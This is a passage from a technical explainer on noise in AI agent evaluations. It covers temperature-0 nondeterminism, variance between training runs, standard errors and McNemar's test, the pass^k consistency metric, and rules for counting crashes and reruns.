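| Loading times | Replay a fixed list of actions without a model and compare when each page is ready |
| Site content | Compare the site's data after each reset, or use a copy with a fixed seed |
| Simulated user | Give it the same recorded conversation several times and compare its replies |
| Model judge | Grade the same recordings several times |

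*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of medical agents, tested 12 setups at temperature 0 by sending each the same request 20 times. When the server handled one request at a time, every setup gave 20 identical answers. When other requests were running, four of the 12 gave more than one answer.

In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web programming, 113 of 980 first attempts (11.5%) had different outcomes in a run with a simulated user and a run without one. The user comments only after the first attempt has failed, so it can't have caused these differences. A tester who didn't know that could have mistaken some of this noise for an effect of the user.

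### Why temperature 0 doesn't make a run repeatable

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one, so the same input should give the same output. In practice, the probabilities can change slightly between runs.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example:

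(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the rounding. The answer to one user's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them. For a computer-use agent, that token might be part of a click position, and a different click can lead to a different screen.

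*GYROval* (2026) reports that the Lab got 80 different answers from 1,000 runs at temperature 0. With software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software makes the server roughly a third slower. Commercial providers don't currently guarantee identical answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors can also change the output.

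Even when the model's output is fixed, results can vary because the environment can change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three open models on OSWorld at temperature 0, using software that fixes the model's output. OpenCUA, one of the three, passed 25.9% of the tasks on average but only 18.0% in all three runs. The remaining differences between runs probably came from the desktop and the websites. In a separate experiment, cosmetic changes to the environment lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

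Temperature 0 can also change what the test measures. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of text-based coding agents. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. Across 12 setups with ten runs each, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 didn't reliably reduce the variation. Testing an agent several times at the temperature its users will get is usually more informative than testing it at 0.

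### Variation in training and variation in testing

Training the same way twice can also produce a good agent one time and a bad one the next. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured this while training Holo3, a computer-use model, to correct specific mistakes. They used copies of five websites (LinkedIn, Indeed, Fiverr, Mercor and Shopify) with fixed data, a frozen clock and a reset before every run.

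For three of the sites, the researchers collected three separate batches of training data and trained the model on each batch with eight random seeds, which gave 24 trained agents per site and 72 in total. They showed each agent saved screens and counted how often it chose the right action. On Fiverr, the right action was to stop after placing an order. On Shopify, it was to click a certain field, and on Indeed, it was to click the filter for remote jobs.

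The table shows how much of the variance in these success rates each source explains, calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Source | Fiverr | Shopify | Indeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of training data | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Random seed for training | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Other differences between training runs | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| Choice of saved screens | 23% | 35% | 7% |
| Scoring the same agent again | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

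For the results in the last row, Sahu and Pandey scored saved screens, so no page had to load and an early mistake couldn't affect a later screen. Their conclusion that the noise is never in the evaluation may not hold for tests on live pages.

Results varied a lot in the researchers' live tests. With identical settings, a trained agent succeeded in all five runs and then in none of the next five. The researchers attribute this to the server reloading the model before every run. After they fixed the reloading, a trained agent completed the LinkedIn task in eight of 20 runs, although every run started from the same state.

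A researcher who claims that a training method works has to account for variation between training runs, because testing one agent a hundred times won't show whether it came from a lucky run. A company choosing between finished models can ignore this variation.

Sahu and Pandey made the opposite error in an earlier draft, where they concluded from zero successes on 14 screens that further training couldn't correct the Indeed mistake. When they repeated the training five times, the agents scored 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% on new screens. None scored close to the average of 53%. The exact shares in the table come from one model and three mistakes, so they may not hold for other agents.

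### What more runs and more tasks add

If a test has *n* independent tasks and the agent passes a share *p* of them in one run, the standard error of the score is:

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For an 80% success rate on 361 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 361) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. For 55 tasks, it is 5.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 76% to 84% with 361 tasks and from about 69% to 91% with 55. Related tasks make the real error larger. For example, an agent that fails one variant of a WebArena template will often fail the others.

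Scores for parts of a test vary even more between runs than the overall score. In *TutorialGUI* (2026), a test with six desktop applications, the standard deviation of GPT-5.5's score over three runs was up to 6.5 points for a single application and at most 1.5 points for the average of all six.

Repeating the test helps only with part of the error. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive a formula for *r* attempts at each task:

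SE² = ( *B* + *W*/*r* ) / *n*

*B* is the variance between the tasks' true success rates, and *W* is the average random variance within a task. More attempts per task reduce only *W*'s contribution, while more tasks reduce both contributions.

Suppose the agent scores 80% on 361 tasks. If it has an 80% chance of passing each task, *B* is zero, and running each task ten times instead of once cuts the standard error from 2.1 points to 0.7. If it always passes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, *W* is zero, and the standard error stays at 2.1 points however often the tester repeats the test.

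A common mistake is to count every attempt as a new task. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulated example of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, this mistake gives a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

More tasks are necessary only if the score should say something about tasks outside the test. A developer who wants to know whether an update made an agent worse on these 361 tasks can compare the two versions task by task. Suppose the new version passes 11 fewer tasks, a drop of three points. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use for a similar comparison, looks only at the tasks whose outcome changed:

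χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is the number of tasks that got worse and *c* is the number that got better. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 27 tasks got worse and 16 got better, the result is 121 / 43 = 2.8, so the drop could easily be chance. If 13 got worse and 2 got better, the result is 121 / 15 = 8.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The developer would still have to find out whether the model or the environment caused the drop.

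### pass^k: succeeding every time

Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. One might fail each task at random 10% of the time, so its chance of completing a given task eight times in a row would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. The other might always fail the same 10% of tasks and pass the rest, so it would complete 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. A user could rely on the second agent after learning which tasks to avoid.

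pass^k, the measure from τ-bench, distinguishes the two by averaging the chance of *k* successes in *k* attempts over all the tasks. If an agent passes a task in *c* of *r* attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* attempts:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*r*, *k*)

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts, the estimated chance that it succeeds in all of three attempts (*k* = 3) is 56 / 120, or 47%. Calculating 0.8³ instead gives 51%. That method's estimates are slightly too high on average because it can count the same successful run more than once.

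The table shows Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' results from three attempts at each OSWorld task. The last column is what pass^3 would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every task.

| Model | Average success | pass^3 | pass^3 with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 (with Agent S3) | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

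All three are far above the last column, so these agents mostly pass and fail the same tasks each time. But many tasks are still unpredictable. In ten attempts, GPT-5 with Agent S3 passed about 78% of the tasks at least once and only about 36% every time, so its results varied on roughly 42%.

Newer models have the same problem on business tasks that use tool calls. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. Kimi K3 passed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success (58.3%) but second on pass^20 (46.9%). These pass^20 figures are somewhat high because they use the simpler calculation, which scores a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts as 36% instead of zero.

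Some of the unreliability comes from ambiguous task instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the grader checks, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. An agent may interpret an ambiguous instruction differently on each attempt and so pass only some of them.

When an agent fails every attempt, the task may be broken, or the agent may be making the same mistake each time, such as misreading a number. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k assumes earlier attempts don't change the environment for later ones. An item left in a shopping cart, for example, could make every later attempt fail.

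### Crashes, timeouts and reruns

Some runs end because a connection drops or a machine crashes. If the harness reruns all of them, an agent that crashed the machine gets another attempt. Counting them all as failures may lower an agent's score because of faults in the harness.

How the tester counts network faults can affect the score more than sampling error does. Suppose an agent passes 280 of 361 tasks, fails 61 and loses 20 to network faults. It scores 77.6% if the faults count as failures and 82.1% if the tester leaves them out.

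Faults are also common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, removed about 27% of the runs from its analysis of failures because of infrastructure errors. The published rules differ:

- Reintjes and colleagues rerun or exclude faults at the model provider or in the infrastructure. If a run ends unsuccessfully in a way the model could see, it counts as the agent's failure.
- *InfraBench* (2026) retries failures during setup without a score. Once the agent has started, every run counts, so an agent can't earn a retry by breaking its own environment. If the damage prevents the grader from running, the score is zero.
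- *Accelerate Bench* (2026) replaces runs that the provider or infrastructure interrupted, but counts timeouts and running out of memory as failures. For eight agents, it had 768 scored runs and 345 unscored ones.
- Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has left behind at a timeout, and 11.8% of these runs pass.
- *HippoCamp* (2026) reruns timeouts, empty answers and answers that the harness can't read.

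HippoCamp's rule is probably too lenient for comparing agents. In the Harness² study, rerunning the attempts that Kimi K3 failed because of format errors could have raised its mean from 58 to nearly 89 and hidden those errors.

InfraBench's rule is a better starting point, but it can be too strict when the provider's server fails halfway through a long task. The tester then needs a log showing where the fault occurred. If the harness lost its connection to the model, the agent couldn't have done anything about it, so a rerun is fair. If the browser showed an error page, the agent could have refreshed it, so the run should count.

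In some unclear cases, an agent causes a fault without doing anything wrong, as when an OSWorld agent closes Chrome and disconnects the harness. The tester should then repair the harness and repeat the task for every agent.

Retrying a single request to the model is different from rerunning the whole task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) allows up to three tries per request, because the run continues from the same point and still counts as one attempt. But a retry can produce a different action, and the environment may change while the harness waits, so the harness should log every retry.

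Testers should set these rules before they see any scores and apply them to both passed and failed runs. If they check only failed runs for network faults, reruns can raise the score but never lower it. They should also publish the number of faults for each agent and the score with all faults counted as failures, so readers can see how much the rules affect the score.
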